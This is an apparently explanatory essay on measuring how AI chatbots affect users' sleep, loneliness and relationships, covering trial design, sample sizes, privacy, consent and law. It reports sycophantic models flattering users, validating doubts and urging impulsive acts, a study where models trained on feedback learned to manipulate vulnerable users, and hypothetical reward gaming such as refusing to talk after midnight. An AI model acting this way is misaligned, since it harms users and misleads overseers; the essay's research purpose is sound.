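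Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the full report, says that time spent on Claude.ai, days active, number of conversations and length of time as a user had almost no correlation with any of the four scores. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not have significantly lower well-being, though these groups were small. Changes in use between March and September were also mostly unrelated to changes in well-being.

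"Almost no correlation" does not rule out effects of the size found in trials. If the half of the sample with heavier use were 0.1 SD lonelier than the other half, use and loneliness would correlate at only about 0.05. The correlation would be even smaller if many participants also used other chatbots.

How people used AI was more closely related to well-being. Anthropic gave each person a score for "intentionality", meaning how far they used AI by choice and felt in control of it. The score correlated with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), feeling capable (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). When the researchers adjusted for some people's tendency to rate everything highly, the last two correlations weakened but the first two remained fairly clear.

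Anthropic explains the link with relationships by suggesting that people who feel disconnected from others may open an AI without thinking when they could have asked a friend. If so, loneliness at least partly causes the habit. Intentionality would also be hard to measure from logs alone, because Joan's 11 pm session looks much the same whether she planned it or drifted into it.

Participants' ratings of their relationships did not change significantly over the six months. The survey detected a 0.09-point fall on a five-point scale in how capable people felt, so it would probably have detected a similar fall in relationship ratings. But an average can stay the same when some people's relationships improve and others' get worse. In interviews with 578 users about their relationships, 48% said AI had changed nothing, 10% used it to work through emotions or understand other people, and 8% used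 it to prepare for conversations. However, 7% had begun turning to AI instead of asking people for help, 4% used it in place of some emotional conversations with others, and 5% described friction or distance.

The logs also show that Claude became less sycophantic. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies. By September these figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic attributes partly to its own efforts. Over roughly the same period, users' life satisfaction and relationships barely changed. This is weak evidence that sycophantic replies were not greatly harming the average user's social life. The evidence is weak because the seasons and the models' abilities also changed, and nobody kept using the old versions for comparison. Most people had also seen few such replies, so their decline would hardly affect an average.

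The study had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, so it can't show whether AI caused the changes it found. For example, the fall in feeling capable was three times as large among 18- to 24-year-olds, but many of them start a course or a job in September. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) lists other weaknesses. Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey, and Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said using validated measures would have been fairly easy. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted Anthropic's conflict of interest but thought the findings fit his own observations.

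The missing 72% are probably the bigger problem. Anthropic could presumably see in its logs whether they had kept using Claude, but it could not see how they were doing.

### When users report what happened next

Some users come back and say how things turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and for signs that the user had acted on them. Anthropic's summary describes people who sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition". Others appeared to have ended relationships or become isolated after Claude confirmed a false belief.

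Such statements are one of the few kinds of direct evidence about a user's social life in a log, but they are rare. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 9.5% had the potential to distort the user's judgement or actions, while only about 0.57% contained signs that the user had acted. The true share who acted could be much higher, because the researchers saw only snapshots, and someone who sends the message doesn't show up in the data unless she mentions it in the same conversation. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the people who said they had acted really had.

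Users' ratings also show some regret. People gave potentially distorting conversations more thumbs up than usual, but when the text suggested they had acted against their own values or judgement, their ratings were lower than usual. People who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Regret is therefore a poor warning sign for delusions, because people have to stop believing something before they can regret believing it.

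### Facebook's survey of harmful use

Developers can also ask users directly whether a product is harming their sleep or relationships, as Facebook did years before ChatGPT existed. Computing's *Facebook's own research show the platform negatively impacts one in eight users* describes a 2021 Wall Street Journal report on internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen. Facebook's researchers had found that about 12.5% of users reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work or relationships. The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users* puts this at more than 360 million of 2.9 billion users, and gives a lower estimate of about 10% for the United States.

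This share is around 80 times as large as OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment, but the two are not comparable. They cover different products and problems, and everyone who takes a survey is asked the question, while a classifier counts only people who raise the subject themselves. If OpenAI asked a random sample of users whether ChatGPT was making them sleep less, far more than 0.15% might well say yes.

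Meta, the newly renamed parent company of Facebook, objected to the reporting in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021). It called it irresponsible to use one internal study to speculate about how many people had a problem, and pointed to tools it had built, such as daily time reminders. Meta also released an annotated internal document, *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), which says that estimates vary with the definitions and questions researchers use and that neither industry nor academia has agreed on a standard. The document adds that people's answers about whether Facebook disrupts their sleep may partly reflect cultural expectations.

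Meta had an interest in making the number seem uncertain, but these objections are reasonable. A user who is asked whether Facebook disrupts her sleep has to work out the cause herself, and she can't observe how she would have slept without Facebook.

The problem was worth addressing even if the survey overstated the share tenfold, because more than 36 million people would still have been affected. The researchers suggested ways to reduce harmful use, and Facebook adopted some of them but disbanded the team in 2019, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Reportedly Aware of 'Problematic Issue' Of Usage* (2021).

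## How a developer could build and test such a signal

A developer can give two versions of an assistant to two similar groups of people and see which group sleeps longer. Facebook instead asked users to judge how a product affected their sleep.

### A panel of volunteers

Logs are not enough for this comparison, so the developer needs users who agree to share more. A workable design has five steps:

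1. Recruit adults who already use the assistant and wear a watch to bed, since late chats distort sleep estimates from phones. Record their sleep and activity for a month without changing anything.
2. Ask them each morning how they slept, and each week how they have felt and how many people they have met in person.
3. Randomly assign them to the current version or the new one, and let them use it as much as they like.
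4. Before looking at any results, write down which outcome will decide the matter, how large a loss is too large and how to analyse the data.
5. Keep measuring for at least three months, including people who stop using the assistant.

Assigning people to groups by coin toss could by chance put more long-standing users in one group. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by sorting participants by how intensively they used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were, then randomising within each category. A panel could also sort people by how often they chat after midnight, which the developer can see in its logs.

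Members of the panel don't need to know which version they have, so they have less reason than people who give up ChatGPT to report what they think the researchers want to hear. Regular users may still notice a change of version. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched negative reviews of a chatbot app to its versions and found that reviewers often compared a new version with earlier ones. A fall in mood just after an update could therefore come from the change itself. The developer could test this by including new users, who haven't used an earlier version.

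A developer can use one panel to test several features at once. In one trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm the model was, what people discussed and whether the model could see their earlier chats. Letting the model see earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. A developer could randomly assign a new model and a new voice in the same way, and each person's data would help to evaluate both.

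The developer could also measure an effect of use by adding a group that does another task instead of using the assistant. People may do that task as regularly as they would use the assistant. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, both the chatbot users and the word-game players did their task on about 6.6 days a week.

Fixing the outcome in advance matters because a panel produces many. If a developer tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, at least one has a 40% chance of differing significantly between two identical versions. Even careful researchers change their plans, as Zhao and colleagues did when they registered one analysis and then made another their main one, though they disclosed the change. A company with a launch date has much stronger reasons than researchers do to prefer one analysis to another.

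The developer also has to decide how much lost sleep it would accept, because a panel that is too small can show "no significant difference" even when users are losing sleep. With 1,570 people in each group and an SD of 60 minutes, the margin of error is about four minutes either way. A measured difference of zero would then rule out a loss of ten minutes a night, but not a loss of three.

Some effects take time to appear. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after the trial, though the difference was not significant when it ended. A developer that wants to release a new version before three months have passed could release it to most people and keep a random group on the old one. This would at least reveal slow harm while it could still be reversed. Features such as memory and voice often outlast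 any one model, so long trials of them are easier to justify.

### How many people the panel needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. For an effect of 0.1 SD, about the size of the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI, the developer needs about 1,570 people per group.

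Harm that affects only a small share of users is much harder to detect. Suppose the new version shortens sleep by 30 minutes a night for 2% of users and does not affect anyone else. Among 800 million users, that would be 16 million people, but average sleep would fall by only 0.6 minutes. If sleep has an SD of 60 minutes, this is an effect of 0.01 SD, and the developer needs about 157,000 people per group to detect it, a hundred times as many as for an effect of 0.1 SD.

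Other designs need fewer people. In the table, "expected" sleep is predicted from sleep in the month before the trial, assuming that people's average sleep in that month correlates at 0.8 with their average during the trial.

| Who loses sleep | What the developer compares | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of users lose 30 minutes | Average sleep | 157,000 |
| 2% of users lose 30 minutes | Average sleep, adjusted for the month before | 56,000 |
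| 2% of users lose 30 minutes | Share who sleep at least 60 minutes less than expected | 77,000 |
| 10% of a high-risk group lose 30 minutes | Average sleep, adjusted for the month before | 2,300 |
| 0.5% of users lose 2 hours | Average sleep, adjusted for the month before | 56,000 |
| 0.5% of users lose 2 hours | Share who sleep at least 90 minutes less than expected | 8,100 |

Baseline data help because most of the variation in sleep comes from consistent differences between people. Adjusting for a baseline that has a correlation of r with the outcome multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², which is 0.36 here.

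A developer can find concentrated harm with fewer participants by counting users with large sleep losses than by comparing averages, but only if each affected user loses a lot of sleep. After the adjustment, people's sleep still differs from the prediction with an SD of 36 minutes, so someone who has lost half an hour looks like someone having an ordinary month. Counting people with large losses then takes more participants than comparing averages. But if the same total loss falls on a quarter as many people, who each lose two hours, counting them takes about a seventh as many participants. These figures assume that sleep follows a bell curve, but some people lose a lot of sleep because they have a baby or start night shifts, so the developer would need more participants.

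Recruiting people at high risk reduces the number of participants needed the most, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. But the developer has to guess correctly who is at high risk. People who chat after midnight seem a good group to start with, but heavy use may be a poor guide to risk, as it was in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. A version that is safe for night-time users could also still harm people who use it at work.

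### Health data that chatbots already receive

A university could not realistically recruit 314,000 people with watches, but a developer perhaps could. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The largest panel in the table would need about one in a thousand of these users, some of whom already connect their sleep data.

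In July 2026, OpenAI began letting adult US users connect Apple Health and medical records to ChatGPT on the web and iPhones, including on the free plan. In November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* that the feature had reached Android phones. At launch, OpenAI said that it would not train its models on the connected data or on conversations that used it, whatever settings people chose. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, OpenAI still will not train its models on the data, but it may use the conversations to improve them if a user's settings allow it. The notice lists several other uses, such as alerting people to new trends in their health and preventing fraud, but it does not list research on how ChatGPT affects their health.

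Anthropic announced similar connections for Claude in January 2026, in beta for US Pro and Max subscribers. The data include movement, sleep and activity, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026). Anthropic says it does not train models on users' health data, but its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* allows it to use such data "in an aggregated form" to develop, test and improve its services. Comparing the average sleep of people using two different versions of Claude might fit that description.

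In May 2026, Google began rolling out an AI coach in the Google Health app, formerly the Fitbit app. The coach runs on Gemini models, and Google lists sleep duration, schedule and stages among the data it uses. Google's *FAQs on privacy* (2026) rules out using Fitbit users' health data for Google Ads, and says that chats with the coach do not train the underlying models unless users opt in under a separate research agreement. Users who opt in let Google use de-identified data to develop products and train AI. Google therefore has a group of volunteers who share both sleep data and chats. But these chats are with a fitness coach, and someone who stays up until 2 am talking to an AI is more likely to be using a different one.

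A panel would still need its own consent, because people who connect a watch to get advice have not agreed to an experiment. It should also keep the data away from the assistant. In one of OpenAI's illustrations, ChatGPT recommends a 25-minute walk after dinner because of the user's recent activity and a missed workout. If one version of the assistant gives more such advice than another, a difference in users' activity might come from the advice, which users without a connected watch would never get.

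### Who joins, and what joining changes

People who agree to all this are unusual. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants, though they asked people to give up AI, which is more than a panel would ask. A fifth of the participants then left before the end. At that rate, a developer that needs 1,570 people per group to finish would need to start with about 1,960.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among the volunteers, but they may not represent all users. Someone embarrassed about how late she stays up has a reason not to share her sleep data. If the new version harms 2% of all users but only 1% of volunteers, the developer will measure only half the harm and will need about four times as many volunteers to detect it. The developer can compare volunteers' logs with everyone else's and give more weight to volunteers who resemble the users who didn't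 volunteer. This would not correct for differences that the logs don't record, such as living alone.

Other products can also hide an effect. If the new version is less willing to chat at 1 am, Joan may open a rival's app instead, and only her watch would show that she was still awake. Zhao and colleagues could block other assistants because their participants had agreed to go without AI. A developer comparing two versions can hardly do that, and arguably shouldn't, because users will also be free to switch after the release.

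Effects can also spread between users. If Joan's best friend gets a version that leads her friend to stay at home, Joan has one fewer person to have dinner with, whichever version Joan has. Both groups then see fewer people, so the difference between them shrinks. Assigning versions by household or town reduces this problem but requires many more participants, because people who live near each other also share weather, holidays and employers.

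Being watched also changes behaviour. On Google's page for its health coach, the basketball player Stephen Curry calls the experience "a constant reminder of prioritizing your health". In a panel, such a reminder could make both groups go to bed early and hide the harm that the new version does to people who aren't reminded. The developer could try to reduce this effect by hiding the sleep scores from participants and ignoring the first few weeks of data, since people may forget about the watch over time. Because it has timestamps for all its users, it could also check whether participants chat less at night after joining than similar people who were not invited.

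### When the developer cannot randomise

Sometimes everyone must get an update, for instance because the old version has a security flaw. The simplest alternative is then to compare users before and after the update, assuming that the earlier trend would have continued without it.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They fitted a line to the frequency of each topic and let its slope change only at one of twelve major model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A version of the method using only data available at the time would have detected the rise by that October, six months before GPT-4o's flattery became a public controversy.

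This is impressive for data that anyone can collect, but it isn't evidence of harm, and the cause is uncertain. People post about what they think is worth sharing, so posts about emotional use could increase once it becomes a talking point, even if the use itself doesn't. Anything else that began in the same month would also look like an effect of GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims from this kind of analysis need strong assumptions.

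A staggered release gives the developer a comparison group. If Spain gets the new version in October and Portugal gets it in December, Portugal shows what November might have been like without it. The calculation, known as difference in differences, is

effect = (Spain after − Spain before) − (Portugal after − Portugal before)

Suppose that after an update is released only in Spain, average sleep falls from 7 h 5 min to 6 h 55 min there and from 7 h 10 min to 7 h 4 min in Portugal. The estimated effect is −10 − (−6) = −4 minutes. It does not matter that the Portuguese slept longer at the start, but the method assumes that sleep would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the update. The developer can check whether sleep changed equally in earlier months, but a run of late football matches in Spain during the month of the release, November, would still distort the estimate.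 Even data from ten million Spaniards would not fix this, because the matches could affect sleep across the whole country. Releasing the update to 60 cities in a random order would be much better, since the effects of local events would then tend to cancel out.

OpenAI accidentally created a similar comparison when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). A researcher with sleep or mood data from paying and free users could compare how the two groups changed. But people who badly missed GPT-4o may have started paying to get it back, which would move the most attached users into the paying group. Some users had also regarded GPT-4o as a companion, and if they felt worse without it, the cause might be the loss of something familiar. GPT-5 might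 still be better for someone who had never used either model.

Outages remove the assistant altogether, so they can help measure an effect of use but not the difference between two versions. An outage that begins at 11 pm in Berlin begins at 2 pm in San Francisco. If late chats delay sleep, Berliners should go to bed earlier that night, while San Franciscans should not. The comparison assumes that nothing else affected when Berliners went to bed, and that the outage affects sleep only by stopping the chats. The first assumption may be wrong because heavy demand can cause an outage, so the evening may already be unusual. The second may be wrong because losing the assistant could upset people enough to affect their sleep, and Kirk and colleagues mention reports of distress among users cut off from their AI companions. An outage is also too short to reveal much about friendships.

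### Training a model on the signal

Training models to improve users' scores on the signal would probably make it less reliable. Reported mood is useful evidence because people usually report feeling better when their lives are going better. But a model trained to raise reported mood will learn whatever raises it, which could include flattery, since flattering someone is easier than improving their life.

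OpenAI has already had this problem with a simpler measure, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 included a new reward based on them. OpenAI said the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

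Average results might not reveal harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained models on feedback from simulated users, including people talking to a chatbot therapist. They made a small fraction of these users gullible or overdependent, so that they would give good feedback when manipulated. The models learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everyone else. A model trained on real users' moods might do the same, and the users it manipulated would report the greatest improvement.

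Behavioural measures are harder to improve through flattery, but a model can still improve them without helping users. A model rewarded for less use at night could refuse to talk after midnight. This wouldn't help an insomniac who opens another app, and it would leave a nurse on a night shift or a parent with a feverish child without assistance. Sleep data from a watch can also mislead. Watches often mistake lying still for sleep, so an assistant could appear to cure insomnia by persuading people to lie very still.

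### Using the signal to check releases

It is safer to train models on other signals and consult the panel only before or during a release. A yes-or-no decision every few months gives a model far less to exploit than a reward for every conversation. Some risk remains, because choosing between versions is also a form of optimisation. If a developer tested 20 equally good versions on 1,570 people each, the version with the best result would appear to give its users nearly three minutes more sleep than average, just by chance. A developer that chooses a version this way should test it again on new people.

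The main objection to keeping the signal out of training is that developers tend to neglect a goal outside the training process in favor of goals inside it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, notes that OpenAI's release checks include A/B tests of engagement time and thumbs-up ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers thought the April 2025 update seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the A/B test results were good. If the staff who build a model are rewarded for engagement every week and hear about users' sleep twice a year, they will build a more engaging model. On this view, training with an imperfect reward for users' well-being is better than training with none.

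I think the objection is right about companies but does not justify training on the signal.

The testers were overruled in 2025 because nobody had agreed beforehand what would happen if they had doubts. A written limit, such as no release if the panel loses more than five minutes of sleep a night, would let well-being data block a release without making it a training reward. The limit works only if the people who want to launch the model cannot waive it.

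A panel could have stopped that update only if OpenAI had run the panel before the release, because the company began to withdraw the update after three days. A panel is better suited to slow changes, like the rise in emotional use that Dai and colleagues traced to the months after GPT-4o's launch.

A limit also doesn't show engineers how to build a better model. To help with this, the developer could use the panel to find out which cheaper tests predict people's sleep and social contact. If model versions that test as less sycophantic also leave their users less isolated, engineers could train against sycophancy and keep the panel as a check. Models would eventually learn to do well on the test without being any better for people. The developer would notice this when the test scores kept improving but the panel's results did not.

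## Whether developers should measure their users' lives

A company that used a panel of users to check its releases would hold records of thousands of people's sleep, moods and friendships. Some people think developers have a duty to collect such records, but others think a company that wants its users to keep chatting is the least suitable organisation to hold them.

### The case for looking

Outside researchers can do a lot without a developer's help. Zhao and colleagues blocked ChatGPT for people who used it, and Kirk and colleagues altered an openly available model. But only OpenAI can give half of a group an unreleased version of ChatGPT and the other half the current one, and only OpenAI has all users' logs. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on how people use AI, and that public collections of chats over-represent casual use.

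Some harm also appears only after release, far from the people who caused it. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a republished investigation by The Observer, quotes Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, who thinks developers control "dials of belief", such as flattery and memory, whose effects they may never see. It describes Jim, a sign-maker in the west of England, who stopped sleeping after weeks of talking for hours at a time to Grok, xAI's chatbot. His family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. Nobody connected his illness with the chatbot for months, so a developer that waited for complaints would have learned of it late.

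Developers who don't look for signs of harm in their users are also making a choice. The New York Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI's investigators had been searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the company to use its existing safety tools to scan for users at risk, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

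Measuring users' lives doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on the results. After OpenAI's trial with MIT, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break from very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months, according to The New York Times. The critics had a point, since nobody had randomly assigned how long people chatted. But a reminder to take a break has almost no downside, so weak evidence was enough to justify trying one.

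### Intrusion, paternalism and exploitation

People already share more with developers than they realise. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real conversations, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the chats told Cox that users probably have no idea this happens. Adding sleep and heart rate data to these records would make any leak or misuse much worse.

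The best reply is that a panel would ask people's permission first, and that software could analyze the data without anyone reading their chats. But a company may later find new uses for the data. When OpenAI disclosed that it might report some users to the police, critics quoted by Futurism warned that surveillance by technology companies tends to expand under public, corporate and government pressure. A developer could delete the raw data when the trial ends, which protects people better than promising not to misuse it.

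False alarms are a strong objection to flagging individuals but a much weaker one to comparing versions, where they mostly cancel out.

Measurement could also lead a developer to take away something people value. Many users loved GPT-4o despite its flattery, and some held a funeral when OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026, according to the Pulitzer Center's story. Even a sensible rule could hurt a minority. Suppose a new version makes 95% of users sleep nine minutes less but helps the other 5%, who have insomnia, sleep an hour longer. Average sleep falls by about five and a half minutes, so a five-minute limit on the average loss would block the version, and the people with insomnia would not get their extra hour.

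A developer could respond by offering that version as an option. But a developer that ignores sleep still has to choose a default version by some standard, so it isn't leaving the choice to users. According to The Decoder, the version of GPT-4o known internally as "HH" won OpenAI's tests in April 2025 because users came back more often. Choosing a version because people return to it respects their wishes no more than choosing one because they sleep well.

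The most serious objection is that a company able to track people's moods could exploit them. In 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not let advertisers target people by emotional state. The US Federal Trade Commission similarly warns that children may tell AI companions sensitive things because the companions resemble a trusted friend, and that companies could then sell or exploit this information.

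Developers can already infer a lot about mood from what people write, so refusing to run a panel would not remove the temptation to exploit it. The danger comes mainly from connecting the measurements to the assistant or to the team responsible for growth. If an assistant had data showing that a user had slept four hours and felt lonely, it could suggest that she call a friend, or it could be especially charming at midnight to keep her talking. An outside body that held the panel's data and gave the developer only averages would make that kind of manipulation much harder.

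### Consent and Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between friends. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Facebook had a 10% to 90% chance of omitting each such post on a given viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, it omitted a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

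People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. They also used slightly more negative words. The researchers argued that on a network of Facebook's size, effects this small could still change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

But the experiment did not measure how anyone felt. Someone whose feed is full of bad news may hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact. Software that counts single words could also score "not happy" as positive.

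Most of the anger was about consent. The paper treated users' agreement to Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, but Forbes found that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because its researchers saw only results, not users' data. The journal that published the paper later expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules for federally funded research.

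Kramer, who worked at Facebook, said the company wanted to test a common worry that friends' happy posts made people feel left out. Critics attacked Facebook for an experiment meant partly to find out whether its product made people unhappy. Other companies could easily have concluded that they should not run such experiments, or not publish them.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, defended the experiment on the grounds that Facebook constantly changed its feed anyway. When a change is untested, everyone is exposed to a risk and nobody learns what the change does. Meyer, Heck and colleagues later ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, published in 2019 as *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. Many participants objected to randomly comparing two policies even when they would have accepted either one for everybody.

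Meyer's argument works well when a developer compares two versions of an assistant and would be willing to release either. It works less well for a feed that Facebook deliberately made gloomier. It also doesn't justify collecting sleep data, which an ordinary update doesn't require. A developer that uses a panel to compare versions should therefore get explicit consent for the data, even if it could defend the randomisation without consent.

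### Meta's shelved research

Meta, Facebook's owner, later faced almost the opposite accusation, that it had learned about harm and kept quiet. In a project code-named Mercury, it worked with the survey company Nielsen to study what happens when people deactivate Facebook. Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, reports that the research began in 2019 and was meant to cover well-being and daily social interactions, among other things. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025).

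These documents came to light in November 2025 through a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other companies. The districts allege that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the results. They also allege that it told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls (Information for Practice, *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*). Meta opposed unsealing the internal documents (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*).

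Meta says it stopped the study because the methods were flawed. According to HackerNoon, the company had internally attributed the findings to a "media narrative", presumably meaning that people who have read about the harms of Facebook expect to feel better without it. This objection is reasonable, and it applies to every trial in which people knowingly give something up. But at least one researcher on the project argued that the effect on social comparison was causal, and staff compared Meta's conduct to the tobacco industry's, according to TechSpot.

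A flawed method is a reason to run a better study. Meta took part in one in 2020, when it worked with Allcott, Gentzkow and other outside academics on deactivation experiments. The researchers found small improvements in emotional state, which makes Mercury's findings more believable, though participants' expectations could have influenced both results. Unlike in Mercury, the academics had registered their plans in advance and had the final say over their papers, so Meta could not quietly drop a result it disliked.

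A developer that tracks a panel of users should not control how the data are analysed or whether the results are published. It could have outsiders register the analysis plan in advance and publish the results by a fixed date, whatever they show.

### Why knowing about harm can be costly

Under US product liability law, a company's duty to warn generally covers dangers it knew or should have known about. If a developer learns from a panel that a new version reduces users' sleep by ten minutes a night and releases it anyway, lawyers for users who later sue can demand the panel's results and show them to a jury. A developer without a panel could argue that it had no way of knowing about the lost sleep.

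Developers do face legal risk. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm caused by addictive features, the first verdict of its kind, according to the Pulitzer Center's story. The Observer had by then identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of alleged wrongful death or serious psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. In June, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). A lawsuit could also force OpenAI to hand over people's most sensitive chats, which Sam Altman called "very screwed up" (Smith, 2025).

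Ignorance is not a complete defence, because a court may decide that a company should have known about a harm, and this becomes more likely as outside trials find effects. Good measurements can also help a company show that its product did not cause the alleged harm. But these benefits are uncertain and distant, whereas a damaging internal document is a problem as soon as someone writes it, so a cautious lawyer could easily recommend not running the study.

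Legislators could protect internal research from use in lawsuits. Since 2005, US hospitals have had some protection of this kind for error reports they share with patient safety organisations. But similar protection for chatbot developers might hide the kind of evidence that the Mercury documents revealed, and leave injured users without proof.

Requiring every large developer to measure these changes seems better than leaving the choice to each company. Drug companies must pass on reports of serious side effects whether or not they believe the drug was responsible, so a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. If all large developers had to track comparable panels of users, an honest developer would not be the only one with unfavorable results on record.

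### Evaluating a version without watching Joan

A developer that compares versions needs to know how a group slept, but not how Joan slept. It can even make it nearly impossible for anyone to work out her sleep from the published results, by adding random noise to each group's average. In the standard method of differential privacy, the noise has an average size of

b = R / (nε)

where R is the range of possible values, n is the number of people and ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 1, changing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

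Suppose sleep ranges from 0 to 12 hours and each group has 1,570 people. The noise then averages 28 seconds, and the margin of error for the difference between two versions rises only from 4.2 to 4.6 minutes. To publish Joan's sleep with the same protection, the developer would have to add noise averaging 12 hours, which would make the figure useless. The noise doesn't protect her from the developer, which still holds the original data unless an outside body keeps it.

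OpenAI (2026) already uses differential privacy in Signals, a regular publication of statistics on ChatGPT use. Signals covers age groups, countries, work and topics of conversation, but not how users are doing. Technical limits on protecting privacy do not explain that omission.

Helping someone in danger is different because the developer has to know whose account it is. OpenAI says it sends chats from people who seem to be planning to hurt others to a small team that can ban accounts. Citing privacy, it said in September 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

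Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. This work is separate from the rating of chats that Cox describes, and much more distressing. One member of the group, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

A bigger review team would help, but probably not enough. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per person, OpenAI would need 5,000 reviewers working full time on these cases alone. They would also read the most private conversations of many people who were in no danger.

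Reviewers then have to decide what to do. OpenAI once considered reporting a user to the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for reporting and banned the account instead. UnHerd (2026) reports that eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have prevented the killings. But such attacks are so rare that nearly all the extra reports would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone, and armed police would go to some of their homes.

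Milder responses make false alarms more tolerable. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about possible danger. It reports that on one model they improved responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. If the system wrongly flags a novelist researching a suicide scene, she gets an overcautious answer, which is annoying but much better than a police visit. A developer could also use a panel to evaluate versions of its system without building any way to flag individuals.

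### The law in December 2026

Few laws require developers to find out how their products affect people's lives. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor for negative effects of AI companions before and after release. According to Tech Policy Press, such orders let the FTC study an industry without taking action against a specific company. They can reveal what companies measure, but they don't require them to measure anything new.

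The California Legislature has gone further with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe their procedures for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. The reports cannot include anything else, so they will not show whether anyone called a crisis line, slept better or survived. An operator that improves its detection will report more referrals and may look more dangerous than one that misses most cases. An earlier draft, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo independent audits. That count could also have made operators with better detection look worse, but auditors might have noticed the problem.

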